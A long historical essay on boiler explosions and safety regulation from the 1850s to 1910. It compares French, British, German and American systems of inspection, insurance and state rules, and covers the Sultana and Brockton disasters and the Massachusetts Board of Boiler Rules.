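By the 1860s French industrialists were blaming the thickness formula for holding back industry. British boilers did sell for 30 to 40% less, but boilermakers told a government inquiry in 1860 that this was because of the price of coal and metal and Britain's larger, better-equipped workshops. A decree of January 1865 abolished the formula and the annual visits, leaving only a second safety valve and a water-level indicator compulsory. An 1880 decree required owners to have their boilers inspected inside and out every year but did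 not specify who should inspect them. Owners' associations took on some of this work, and by the early twentieth century they inspected about 30% of France's 100,000 boilers.

The French formula for plate thickness may have encouraged an important invention, the boiler that heats water inside narrow tubes. Because the required thickness grew with the diameter, a large shell at high pressure needed very heavy plate. At 10 atmospheres, the formula required 19.2 mm for a shell 100 cm across but only 4.6 mm for a tube 10 cm across, although officials advised making tubes in the fire thicker than that. Julien Belleville developed a boiler with narrow tubes after 1850 and advertised it as explosion-proof. Britain's Royal Navy fitted Belleville boilers to its cruisers in the 1890s. Fressoz thinks the French emphasis on thickness played an important part in the invention. But engineers had good reason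 to use narrow tubes even without the formula, since a narrow cylinder withstands more pressure than a wide one made of the same plate.

### Why Parliament left land boilers alone

British manufacturers told Parliament that government inspectors should not be allowed on private property and that any fixed standard would soon be out of date. They also argued that owners already had every reason to avoid an explosion, which would wreck their works and reputation. The Royal Society members Parliament had invited to advise it admitted that they knew less about industrial practice than the manufacturers did.

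Explosions became more common anyway. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the increase.

British courts put little pressure on owners. A boilermaker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". After a fatal explosion a coroner held an inquest, but the jurors rarely understood boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1869 an Oxford coroner told a jury that there was no money for the scientific investigation it wanted. An injured worker who sued had to overcome the doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable for harm caused by a fellow worker.

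Meanwhile the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that land boilers were the other's responsibility. Boilers killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, when accidents killed 244 railway passengers, but Parliament had regulated railways since 1840. Bartrip argues that the government could leave the boiler problem alone because no important group consistently asked for regulation. The accidents were scattered across many trades, most of the victims were working class, and trade unions did not take up the subject until the mid-1870s.

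### The Manchester association and the insurers

At an inquest in Stockport in 1851, Sir William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, suggested a system of boiler inspection. He first thought local or national government might run it, but by 1853 he had ruled government out. On 23 January 1855, after a year of recruiting, manufacturers formally established what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Of the 635 steam users invited, 271 had enrolled. Part of the association's purpose, in Fairbairn's words, was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

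Members paid a £2 entrance fee and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. In return, the association's engineers visited regularly and reported on the boiler's condition. They could not force the owner to act on the report.

The association would not insure boilers because its committee thought insurance would cause accidents by encouraging carelessness that ought to be punished. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A parliamentary committee later made a similar argument against compulsory inspection, which it feared would weaken owners' sense of responsibility.

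Owners disliked paying for inspection from a body that lost nothing if it missed a defect. In 1859 the association's own chief engineer left to help found a company that sold inspection and insurance together. Competitors followed, including the National Boiler Insurance Company in 1864. That year the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance. By 1865 the company he had helped found covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

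The new company charged 20 shillings a year, of which 17 (85%) were for inspection and 3 for insurance. The Manchester association had originally charged 30 shillings for inspection alone. American insurers, who copied the British idea from 1866, spent about half their premium income on inspection by the 1910s, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. British insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, including once from the inside. They recorded how corrosion was progressing, proposed repairs, and based premiums mainly on the boiler's age.

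The insurers had little power over a customer who ignored them. The chairman of the National company told the 1870 committee that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew its policy. Defective boilers stayed in use after the company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. Customers also disliked stopping production for an internal examination, and the company then had to cancel the policy or examine only the outside.

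Small policies also weakened insurers' reason to inspect. Many owners took out a policy for perhaps £100 to get cheap inspection. According to the *Bradford Observer*, some insurers thought inspections under such policies were not worth the trouble.

Fressoz estimates that in the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, but only about 2 in 10,000 of those inspected by insurers. If a fifth of all boilers were inspected, the rate for the rest was about 7 in 10,000. Even if inspection accounted for the whole difference of 5 in 10,000, it would have saved the insurer an average of only one shilling a year in claims on a £100 policy, and the insurer charged 17 shillings for inspecting. To save 17 shillings, inspection would have had to prevent losses averaging £1,700 per explosion. Most owners with small policies were therefore buying inspection for its own sake, and the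 insurer's financial stake did little to guarantee its quality.

### Did inspection work, or did careful owners buy it?

The gap between 6 and 2 is uncertain because nobody knew how many boilers Britain had. Fressoz's sources put the number at about 90,000 in the 1860s. With 483 explosions over the decade, that gives 5.4 per 10,000 boilers a year, close to Fressoz's figure. But the estimates given to the 1870 committee ranged from 100,000 to 200,000, which would lower the rate to between 2.4 and 4.8. If the rate was 2.4, insured boilers were hardly safer than the rest.

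Even if the gap was real, inspection may not have caused it. Bartrip reports that the committee heard a suggestion in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were those already keeping their boilers in good order. Insurers also influenced which boilers stayed insured, since they charged more for old ones and could drop dangerous ones.

The national explosion rate is a partial check on whether insurance made boilers safer. If insurance had only sorted careful owners from careless ones, insured boilers would have looked safer and the others worse, but the rate for all boilers would not have fallen as insurance spread.

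The national rate did fall, from about 5.4 to 3.2 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. Bartrip's figures average 48 explosions a year in the 1860s and 38 from 1880 to 1885, while the number of boilers rose from about 90,000 to 120,000 by the late 1880s, according to Fressoz's sources. Over the same period, the share of boilers under inspection grew from less than a fifth to about half. With rates of 2 per 10,000 for inspected boilers and 7 for the others, that change alone would have cut the national rate from 6 to 4.5.

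Boiler construction was also changing. From 1865 boilermakers began replacing wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and in the 1870s they began drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. France's rate also fell, from about 6 in the 1860s to 4.8 in 1882–92, although the government had dropped the thickness rule and owners' associations inspected only a minority of boilers. Inspection probably prevented some explosions, since it could find the corrosion that Marten's cases describe, but the comparison of 2 with 6 exaggerates how many it prevented.

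### The laws of 1882 and 1901

The inspection companies used their influence to keep the state out of boiler inspection. In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under the Board of Trade. Directors of one insurer went to London to lobby against it, and the MPs withdrew it without a debate. A select committee then took evidence in 1870 and 1871. Nine of its members represented Lancashire constituencies, and its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection and recommended making owners prove that an explosion was not their fault. Hick and three other MPs put its main proposals into a bill, which failed for lack of parliamentary time.

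Trade unions instead wanted everyone who tended a boiler to be examined and certified, and they called for this almost every year from 1875. Wages were at stake, as with the American steamboat licences, and the unions claimed that employers opposed certificates because they would raise pay.

Parliament finally passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, after a run of explosions that included one at Batley, in Yorkshire, where 16 people died. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association. The Act required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, which could then investigate them. It did not require anyone to inspect a boiler or license its attendant, and it exempted boilers in mines, homes, government service and certified steamships. An Act of 1890 ended most of those exemptions. Union leaders supported the 1882 law because the Employers'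 Liability Act of 1880 had made it easier to sue a negligent employer, and an official inquiry could help show who was at fault.

Britain made inspection of factory boilers compulsory with the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, which took effect in 1902, more than 90 years after the country's first recorded boiler deaths of the nineteenth century. The Act required every factory boiler to have a safety valve, a steam gauge and a water gauge, and to be thoroughly examined by a "competent person" at least every 14 months. That person did not have to be a government inspector, so the insurers' engineers could continue to examine boilers.

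Bartrip thinks the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government intervention. The voluntary system did not reach many of the worst boilers, because their owners could decline to join.

### Germany: associations with official standing

German states regulated boilers before owners organised inspections. Prussia required a permit to run a steam engine or boiler from 1831, according to the Association of German Engineers' *Da stelle mer uns ma janz dumm*. The change to inspection by owners began in Baden, where a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865. Baden's boiler operators responded by organising regular voluntary inspections on the English model, as Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes. On 6 January 1866 they founded a society to supervise and insure steam boilers. Twenty boiler owners took part, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*,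 which calls the society the first of its kind on the European mainland, although Fressoz dates a similar association in Alsace to 1865.

Textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen followed in 1872 with an association whose own engineers checked members' boilers, according to TÜV Rheinland, the company that grew out of it. Another association formed in Hanover in 1873.

From 1871, German boiler owners who belonged to an association no longer had to accept inspection by a state official. Those who stayed out still did, whereas under Britain's voluntary system owners who avoided the insurers avoided inspection altogether. The German exemption gave owners a reason to join, and the state did not have to employ all the engineers. TÜV Nord's *From DÜV to TÜV* records that 28 associations with 273 engineers were watching 89,000 boilers across the German Empire by 1900, or about 326 per engineer.

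German boiler owners paid for their own inspections, as American steamboat owners had under the 1838 Act. But the Germans paid collectively, through an association that employed the engineers and could lose its official privilege.

The associations gradually began inspecting other machines too. In 1936 the Nazi government put them under state control and renamed them Technische Überwachungs-Vereine (technical inspection associations, or TÜV), according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mit Sicherheit Zukunft gestalten*. After the war, the associations kept the initials and restored their self-government. According to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV*, the three largest TÜV companies now employ more than 50,000 people worldwide and also test cars, products and data security, and the state still commissions the associations to perform some public duties.

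### Four countries compared

Fressoz collects rates for four countries from official statistics and later engineering histories. The rates cover 1882 to 1892, after France had dropped its thickness rule and while about half of British boilers were insured. The last column gives deaths per explosion.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per explosion |
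|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The American rate is about four times the British and French rates and nine times the German one. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The United States had no national safety standards for boilers at the time, except on steamboats. Fressoz points to another difference, the many American boilers in remote sawmills, which often used poor machinery with hardly any supervision.

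Smaller gaps mean much less, because countries did not necessarily count the same events as explosions. Dividing Bartrip's yearly British counts for 1882 to 1885 by 120,000 boilers gives about 2.6 deaths per 10,000 boilers, close to the table's 2.4, but only 3.3 explosions, against the table's 4.9. The table probably includes minor bursts that Bartrip's source left out, which would make British explosions look more common and less deadly. The 1882 Act's broad definition of a boiler may have added some of these bursts.

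France and Britain had almost the same explosion rate, but French explosions killed twice as many people. The difference might come from what each country counted or from where the boilers stood. France also had mobile steam engines that threshed grain in the fields, and these were less safe than factory boilers.

Germany's low rates are some evidence that its associations improved safety, but Germany also had permits and state inspectors, and the table does not separate boilers in associations from the rest. Measuring how much the associations improved safety would also require German rates from before 1866, which the table does not include.

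## The Hartford company: insurance sold with inspection, from 1866

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1866, inspected its customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one exploded. American factory owners could thus buy much the same service as British ones in the years when American boilers exploded about four times as often. The company had no American competitor until 1883, and boilermakers eventually adopted its construction rules.

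### The Polytechnic Club and the *Sultana*

In the autumn of 1857, ten young men in Hartford, including a foreman from the Colt gun factory, formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science and mechanics. They often talked about boilers. According to HSB, as the company now calls itself, American boilers were exploding almost every four days in the 1850s, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two that way. The club proposed what the encyclopedia article *Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* calls a "Guaranteed Steam Boiler Inspection". An engineer would examine the boiler, and the seller of the inspection would cover the owner's losses if it exploded anyway. The members thought the guarantee would encourage owners to have their boilers inspected and reassure them that the inspector had done the job properly.

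The club broke up during the Civil War, and a group led by a Colt manager, R. W. Jarvis, revived the idea in 1866. Connecticut chartered the company that May. HSB counts its history from 30 June, while Fressoz puts the founding in 1867. The club had begun two years before the first British company sold inspection and insurance together, so its members may have reached the idea independently. But Fitch wrote in 1916 that the founders drew on the English companies' experience when they set their first prices.

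The deadliest boiler explosion in American history happened between the club's proposal and the company's founding. Early on 27 April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis while taking Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. It was carrying more than six times as many people as its certificate allowed. Estimates of the dead range from 969, the lowest in Nautilus Federation's *Ships of the past sultana*, to 1,947, the highest in US Deadly Events' *1865 — April 27, Steam Sultana explodes/burns*.

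One of the boat's four boilers had begun to bulge and leak on the way up from New Orleans. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* reports that the captain was short of money and unwilling to wait three or four days for a new boiler, so at Vicksburg he settled for a riveted patch thinner than the original plate. *Sultana Fire* (Voulgaris, 2025) reports that R. G. Taylor, who made the repair, said the captain was in a hurry and would not allow time for the work the boiler needed. The government was paying well for each soldier, and the captain took on far more than the boat could safely carry. The boat had one lifeboat and 76 life preservers. A common explanation of the explosion is that the top-heavy boat rocked, and water from the boilers on the high side ran onto red-hot iron in boilers that were low on water.

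HSB and ASME both present the company as partly a response to the *Sultana* disaster, but the dates support only a loose connection. The club had proposed guaranteed inspection before the disaster, so the *Sultana* did not give the founders the idea, though it may have helped them find customers. The disaster got little attention because it happened less than two weeks after President Lincoln's death, when newspapers were full of the assassination and the end of the war. Carleton College's *The Sinking of the SS Sultana* adds that readers were used to battle reports with far longer casualty lists. ASME also writes that the deaths created public demand for safer boilers, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of how little the press said about them.

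### Why the business came first

When the *Sultana* exploded, federal law already required steamboat inspections, and the captain had exceeded the limit on the boat's certificate, so Congress had no obvious gap to fill. Boilers on land had no federal rules, so a company could offer their owners something new. It needed a charter and some paying customers, which were easier to get than a majority in Congress.

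Even so, HSB was founded 25 days before U.S. Congress' *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives* became law on 25 July 1866. The act also had a more recent trigger than the *Sultana*. Between 28 January and 2 February 1866, explosions destroyed the *Miami*, the *Missouri* and the *W. R. Carter*, killing about 365 people by an estimate quoted in US Deadly Events' *1866 — Jan 28, steamer Miami boiler explosion & fire*. All three boats had tubular boilers, as the *Sultana* did. These had many narrow flues packed close together, which saved fuel, but river mud clogged the spaces between them and was hard to clean out. The *Miami* also had a patched boiler. Its engineers had not reported the patch and said they hadn't known where to find the inspectors.

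Two clauses of the 1866 Act dealt with these weaknesses. New boilers on rivers that flowed into the Gulf of Mexico had to have at least three inches of water around every flue. The *Sultana*'s 46-inch boilers each held 24 five-inch flues, which would not have fitted with gaps that wide. On new boats with four or more boilers in a row, builders had to split the water connection in half, which limited how far the water could run when the boat leaned. Congress also capped the pressure at 150 psi and brought freight boats under inspection.

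According to the historian Osborne, the United States Mail Line, which ran between Cincinnati and Louisville, took its new boat out of service soon after the three explosions. It replaced the tubular boilers with the older type without waiting for the law.

Voulgaris, writing for the Coast Guard, treats the *Sultana* explosion as one reason for the broader steamboat law passed almost six years later, in February 1871. Parts of that law, the U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, fit that view. Captains now needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for bad conduct. Officers had to give each deck passenger a space and keep others from crowding into it, and boats had to carry a life preserver or float for every deck passenger their certificate allowed.

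White gives a more mundane explanation. By 1871 Congress had amended the 1852 Act six times, and it had become too cumbersome to work with. Nobody below the Treasury Secretary was in charge of steamboats, so inspectors who wanted something done had to get the Secretary's attention. The 1871 Act put a supervising inspector-general at the head of the service. It also let the inspectors' board make rules that had the force of law once the Secretary approved them, so inspectors could change technical details without a new statute.

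White's explanation accounts for more of the Act, which kept the basic test and pressure limit set in 1852 for high-pressure boilers. When the Senate passed a steamboat bill in April 1870, the closing exchanges in The Congressional Globe were about inspectors' salaries and whether Nashville should keep its own inspection board. The *Sultana* disaster probably influenced the clauses on crowding and captains, but the inspection service would have needed reorganising anyway.

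### Repairs before cover

The company had the most power over an owner before it issued a policy. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February 1869, when the company had about 2,500 boilers in its care. The company said it had accepted no risk until the owner had put the boiler in good repair. This reduced the moral hazard that had worried the Manchester association, since an owner could not insure a boiler instead of repairing it. But an owner who found the repairs too expensive could keep running the boiler uninsured.

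That month the inspectors condemned four boilers, and the owners were replacing them. In one, an inspector tapped the corroded plates with a hammer and broke through. The company said it had found many such cases in places where the law already required a yearly inspection, because state and city inspectors applied only a hydrostatic test, which takes no account of rust or scale. The company's inspectors also found 22 overloaded safety valves, three of which didn't work at all.

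Twenty years later Hartford Steam Boiler was inspecting on a much larger scale, according to the January 1890 issue of its monthly journal, *The Locomotive*.

| | February 1869 | November 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers visited | 332 | 9,204 |
| Examined inside | 84 | 3,552 |
| Defects found | 226 | 8,746 |
| Dangerous defects | 26 | 681 |
| Dangerous defects per 100 boilers visited | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Boilers condemned | 4 | 36 |

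In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. Over ten years they found 1,685,920 defects in total. Scale and sediment made up 39% of the 1915 defects, but inspectors rated only about one such case in 20 as dangerous. Defective tubes were much less common but accounted for 30% of the dangerous defects. Inspectors also found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

Fitch thought these figures made it clear that inspection had probably prevented some disastrous explosions. That is likely, but we can't tell from the figures how many. If 7 in every 100 boilers in the country had a dangerous defect, and about 20 in every 10,000 exploded each year, then only about one dangerous defect in 35 led to an explosion within a year. Boilers that nobody inspected were probably in worse condition, which would make the proportion smaller still. The number of defects also grew with the number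 of boilers the company visited, so a rising total mainly reflects more business.

### How the premium worked

At first the company charged a percentage of the sum insured, starting at 1% and rising to 1.5% for boilers that ran at higher pressure, with a minimum of $30 a year. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 at 80 psi. This method became less workable as policies grew, because a boiler costs the same to inspect whether its owner insures it for $2,000 or $50,000. The percentages fell over the years, and insurers finally dropped the method in 1913. In 1916 Fitch gave a formula that separated the two costs:

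Premium = 2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L

Here M is the cover in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers and L is an extra charge for districts that are expensive to reach. The insurer sets aside $2 for losses on each $1,000 of cover, plus 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler, since more boilers mean somewhat more risk. The $25 per boiler pays for inspection, commissions and office expenses. The table applies the formula to a plant with two boilers in a district with no extra charge.

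| | $4,000 of cover | $100,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Losses: 2M | $8.00 | $200 |
| Losses: N × 0.10M | $0.80 | $20 |
| Inspection and expenses: N × 25 | $50.00 | $50 |
| Premium | $58.80 | $270 |
| Share for inspection and expenses | 85% | 19% |

Across all its policies, an insurer spent about half its premium income on inspection.

On the smaller policy the insurer expected to pay out only $8.80 a year, so inspection could save it little, as with small British policies. On the larger policy it expected to pay out $220, so a $50 inspection was worthwhile if losses would have been at least 23% higher without it. An insurer had a strong financial reason to inspect well only when it stood to lose a lot, and an insurer of AI-run robots would face the same calculation.

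Until shortly before 1916, insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler a suitable average amount of cover. When three boilers exploded in Milwaukee in 1909, the loss was about $125,000, more than eight times what cover at that level would have paid. The early policies covered only boilers, machinery and buildings, so insurers paid nothing when a worker died. By 1916 a single policy could also cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, and new state compensation laws were making those claims more expensive. The insurers' financial interest in saving lives thus came largely from changes in the law.

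The formula might also have kept small owners away, because it charged them a higher rate. A mill with one boiler and $1,000 of cover would pay $27.10, or 2.7% of the sum insured, before any extra charge for distance. The two-boiler plant with $100,000 of cover would pay 0.27%. Inspectors in the South and West spent more time and money travelling between boilers, so the extra charge would often have fallen on remote mills, where inspection was most needed.

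### From defects to specifications

Inspectors saw the same mistakes in many plants, and the company used their findings to advise owners and builders. The January 1890 issue of its journal opens with a heating system whose pipes banged and whose pump kept failing. Steam returning to a tank entered below the surface of the cold water and condensed so suddenly that the shock travelled through every building on the system. The journal described such faults as very common and printed drawings of the wrong and right arrangements.

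The company could also make its advice a condition of insurance. In 1919 it required customers with steam heating boilers to fit a loop of pipe that keeps the boiler from emptying if the pipe returning its water leaks. Heating engineers still call this the Hartford loop.

According to ASME, the company supervised the construction and installation of boilers from 1879. In 1888 it drew up the Hartford Standards, its rules for building boilers. Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the following year as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. By Brennan's dates, the standards came 22 years after the company's founding, though HSB writes that they "quickly" became the specifications for boilers.

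Makers probably had a commercial reason to agree on these rules, since customers could more easily insure a boiler that met them. But the rules remained voluntary. A sawmill owner could still buy a cheaper boiler that didn't meet them, and no law required the owner to insure it.

### Whether the company made American boilers safer

Fitch reported that inspection lowered insurers' losses, and that cutting back on it risked raising them by a much larger proportion. Fressoz, however, concludes that the Hartford company failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as insurers and associations had done in Europe. The American rate of 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year supports the claim about risk. But neither Fitch nor Fressoz compares the explosion rates of insured and uninsured American boilers, and the company could have made its own customers safer while the national rate stayed high.

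Fressoz does not say how many American boilers the company covered, but a rough estimate from the company's journal is about a quarter in 1889. British insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers in the 1880s. The company's inspectors made 9,204 visits in November 1889, which implies about 22,000 insured boilers if they saw each one five times a year, as British insurers did. The journal had listed 161 explosions that year by the end of November, a pace of about 176 a year, which at Fressoz's explosion rate implies about 88,000 boilers in the country. If the company's inspectors visited less often than the British did, its share was higher.

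The company did not inspect many of the worst boilers. Of the 170 explosions it recorded in 1880, 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking plants, and the next largest group had 19. Fitch agreed that sawmill boilers exploded considerably more often than those of power and street railway companies, and attributed this at least partly to poor care. The scattered mills and the freedom to go uninsured better explain America's higher overall casualty rate, because they left boilers unchecked. Fitch attributed the rate to rapid industrial growth and a national spirit of "hustle", but British owners were also commercially ambitious.

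Legal requirements could reach boiler owners whom insurance had missed, as happened with the railways. Railways mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, and explosions were frequent and expensive. A few years before 1916, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways, began requiring its approval for the design, construction and inspection of these boilers. Fitch noticed fewer explosions in the next year or two, but that is too short a period to prove much.

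Steamboats had a longer record, having been under federal inspection since the 1850s. The Waterways Journal reports that after 30 years the death rate had fallen from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million. Those rates cover all steamboat deaths, and boats improved in many ways over that time, so inspection can't explain the whole decline. Still, the decline came in the only part of the American steam industry where owners could not refuse inspection.

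Any such comparison depends on incomplete explosion counts. The company's list for November 1889 begins with a threshing engine that blew up in Dakota on 31 October, because the news arrived too late for the previous list. Remote explosions that killed nobody were probably the easiest to miss. Death tolls are uncertain even for well-known disasters, with published figures for the *Miami* ranging from 40 to 242.

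Counts also depend on what is treated as one explosion. Three boilers burst together at a Pennsylvania coal works on 30 November 1889, and the company gave them a single number. Thirty-six boilers exploded at Shamokin, in the same state, in 1894. Under the company's 1889 method, they would have added one explosion to the 1894 total, rather than the 36 that counting each boiler would give.

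## The Brockton explosion and the first state boiler laws, 1905 to 1912

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people. The Hartford company had been inspecting and insuring the boiler for more than 13 years. By 1912, Massachusetts and Ohio had state boards that wrote binding rules for boilers.

### The Grover factory

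R. B. Grover & Company made the popular Emerson shoe in a large wooden building. Sales grew so fast that the company added a fourth floor. Although the factory had since installed a larger boiler and kept the old one as a standby, Canavan's *The Grover Disaster* blames an overworked boiler designed for three floors. On Sunday 19 March the larger boiler was shut down for cleaning and the engineer, David Rockwell, lit the old one.

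The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) gives the old boiler's history from the insurer's records. E. Kendall & Sons of Cambridgeport built it in 1891 as a cylinder 72 inches across and 17 feet long, with 140 tubes inside. The shell had four rings of 3/8-inch plate, each closed by a lap seam with two rows of rivets. The boiler passed a hydrostatic test at 150 psi in the maker's shop. On 28 December 1904 an inspector examined the inside, found no defects and pronounced the boiler perfectly safe.

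A few minutes before eight on Monday morning, with about 400 people at work, the seam on the rear ring tore open. The front three rings flew 211 feet. One wing of the factory and much of another section collapsed, with about 200 people inside.

Fire broke out within minutes. The Locomotive blamed the open gas jets used in shoemaking, while ASME's *Engineering History* blames burning coals thrown out of the furnace. Gas from broken pipes and oil-soaked floors fed the flames, and the sprinklers failed because the collapse had broken their pipes. Naphtha, a solvent as flammable as petrol, exploded in a shed behind the boiler house. Engineers who studied the disaster for the inquest estimated that without the naphtha only about a quarter as many people would have died, or roughly 15. Boiler rules could have prevented the deaths attributed to the naphtha only by preventing the boiler explosion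 itself.

The Locomotive, ASME and Canavan all give 58 deaths, but Farm Collector gives thirty. The number of injured is 117, 150 or 175, depending on the source. The Locomotive reports 58 dead and 117 others injured among the people in the collapsed part of the building. Fitch's 175 injured, "of whom 58 died", is the same count with the dead included. Canavan's 150 is a separate count of survivors. It may include people hurt elsewhere, since some workers jumped from windows in the part that stayed up, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings.

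### A crack that no inspector could see

Investigators quickly ruled out low water as the cause. Massachusetts already required a fusible plug, and the one in this boiler had not melted. Rockwell died in the explosion, but an assistant who had been with him five minutes earlier said the gauges had shown plenty of water and a safe pressure.

The boiler had failed from a crack in its lap seam, which started on the hidden face of the outer plate. Such a crack would not leak until it broke through the plate or reached a rivet hole. If the plate tore at 50,000 psi, the thin-cylinder formula gives a bursting pressure for a sound shell of these dimensions of 2 × 0.375 × 50,000 ÷ 72, or about 520 psi, ignoring the seams. A long crack four-fifths of the way through the plate would cut that to about 104 psi without changing anything an inspector could see.

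The Hartford company maintained that there was no proof the crack existed when its inspector looked, and that he could not have found it anyway. Most of the crack was probably there at the December inspection, because these cracks grow as pressure bends the plate, and the boiler then stood idle for 81 days, until the day before the explosion. The claim that the inspector could not have found it has better support. At the inquest on 29 March, five boiler experts agreed that no known test could reveal this kind of crack. All five were inspectors, three for insurance companies and two for the state, so they had a shared interest in saying so, but nobody produced a test that would have worked.

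The district attorney, Asa French, found no evidence that anyone was criminally responsible. He blamed "a danger in the structural form of the boiler" and said that whoever had devised the lap-seam type was morally responsible. In April a judge cleared the factory's owners, finding that nobody could have discovered the defect. The judge also rejected rumours about Rockwell's conduct.

These findings cleared the inspector, but they also showed that his certificate gave little assurance against hidden cracks. Boiler experts had known about the problem for years. In December 1897 American Machinist reported that a hidden crack had caused the death of one of the Hartford company's own inspectors, and reprinted part of an article on cracked plates that the company's journal had already run twice. An insurer that could not find these cracks could still have refused to cover old lap-seam boilers,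 but thousands were in use and their owners were its customers.

The alternative was the butt-strap joint, in which the edges of the plate meet without overlapping and the boilermaker rivets strips of metal over the line where they meet. The shell stays closer to a true circle, so it bends less at the joint. Inspectors could not require this joint because they examined boilers that had already been built, so someone had to make rules for building new ones.

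### Lynn and the Massachusetts Act

Brockton had unusual political connections, since the governor of Massachusetts at the time, William L. Douglas, was a leading shoe manufacturer there. Canavan writes that the state's strict boiler laws followed within months of the Brockton explosion, but the Act that led to them did not pass until 1907, after a second explosion.

On 6 December 1906, shortly before seven in the morning, a boiler exploded at the P. J. Harney shoe factory in Lynn, north of Boston. The Boston Globe (1906) reported that the resulting fire destroyed six factories and nine homes. Only about 50 people had arrived for work, and nearly all escaped. Later accounts report one death. Had the boiler exploded half an hour later, about 600 people would have been in the Harney factory and some 2,000 in the factories that burned.

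A state building inspector suspected a defective seam, which he said only a very thorough inspection could have found. The state police's boiler inspectors did not examine insured boilers, and the Harney boiler was insured. Its insurer reported in its returns that it had inspected the boiler regularly.

A state police deputy named Neal told the Globe that his department should thoroughly inspect every boiler, because the insurers did not have to pay for loss of life. Early boiler policies did cover only property, but Neal was also asking for more work for his own department. State inspection would not have made lap-seam cracks visible, and at Brockton the state's inspectors had testified that they could not have found the crack either.

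The next month the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. Legislators had several proposals in front of them that year:

- Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907) dealt with boilers that stayed in one place.
- Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907) would have made insurers report every inspection to the head of the state police.
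- Massachusetts House of Representatives' *Resolve To Provide For Steam Boiler Investigations* (1907) would have paid for investigations and for equipment for the state's inspectors.

Manufacturers objected to what they saw as needless government interference, as British mill owners had complained to Parliament 90 years earlier. ASME helped overcome their resistance. The 1907 Act covered the operation and inspection of boilers and led to a Board of Boiler Rules to write the technical details. Federal steamboat law had used a similar arrangement since 1871.

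### Who appointed the Board, and what it required

ASME has published two incompatible accounts of the Board's origin. *The True Harnessing of Steam* says that ASME assembled the five members and that the legislature endorsed the document they drafted. *Engineering History* says that Massachusetts set up the Board.

The second account is almost certainly right, because the Board is still a state body. The state fire marshal appoints it under the section of state law now in force, Massachusetts Legislature's *Board of boiler rules*, and the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2008) gave it a governor's citation for its hundredth anniversary. The confusion is understandable, because some of the same people worked for both the Board and ASME. John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Board, later chaired the ASME committee that began writing the national code in 1911.

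Under the current law, a state boiler inspector chairs the Board. The other four members are an operating engineer and one representative each for the users, manufacturers and insurers of boilers. This arrangement gives each group a say without letting any of them control the result. The Board had five members from the start, so the early membership may have been similar. If so, insurers, who in Britain had lobbied against state involvement, would have had one vote in five.

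The first rules ran to about three pages. They limited the pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 psi, because cast iron breaks without stretching first, and set performance requirements for fusible plugs and rivets. The Board published its rules in 1908. That year the legislature, the Massachusetts General Court, passed another boiler law, *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908). By 1910, according to Farm Collector, Massachusetts had the strictest boiler inspection law in the country.

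### Ohio: two failed bills and an explosion

After a boiler exploded at Rutland, Ohio, in 1903, a state investigator found that its gauge did not work and somebody had tied down the safety valve. Meigs Independent Press' *In the Open* quotes a newspaper of the time, which reported that the state's chief examiner of engineers would ask the legislature to ban the use of any boiler that an inspector had not approved. Ohio's organisation of steam engineers also campaigned for inspection for several years. In the legislative session before 1910, two bills failed because of opposition.

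On the afternoon of 17 May 1910, three of the seven boilers at the American Sheet and Tin Plate Company's mill in Canton exploded together and knocked the other four off their foundations. The first news report, *Explosion of Seven Boilers*, put the deaths at 30, but the final count was between 15 and 17. About 50 people were injured. By evening, some 10,000 people had come to see the wreck.

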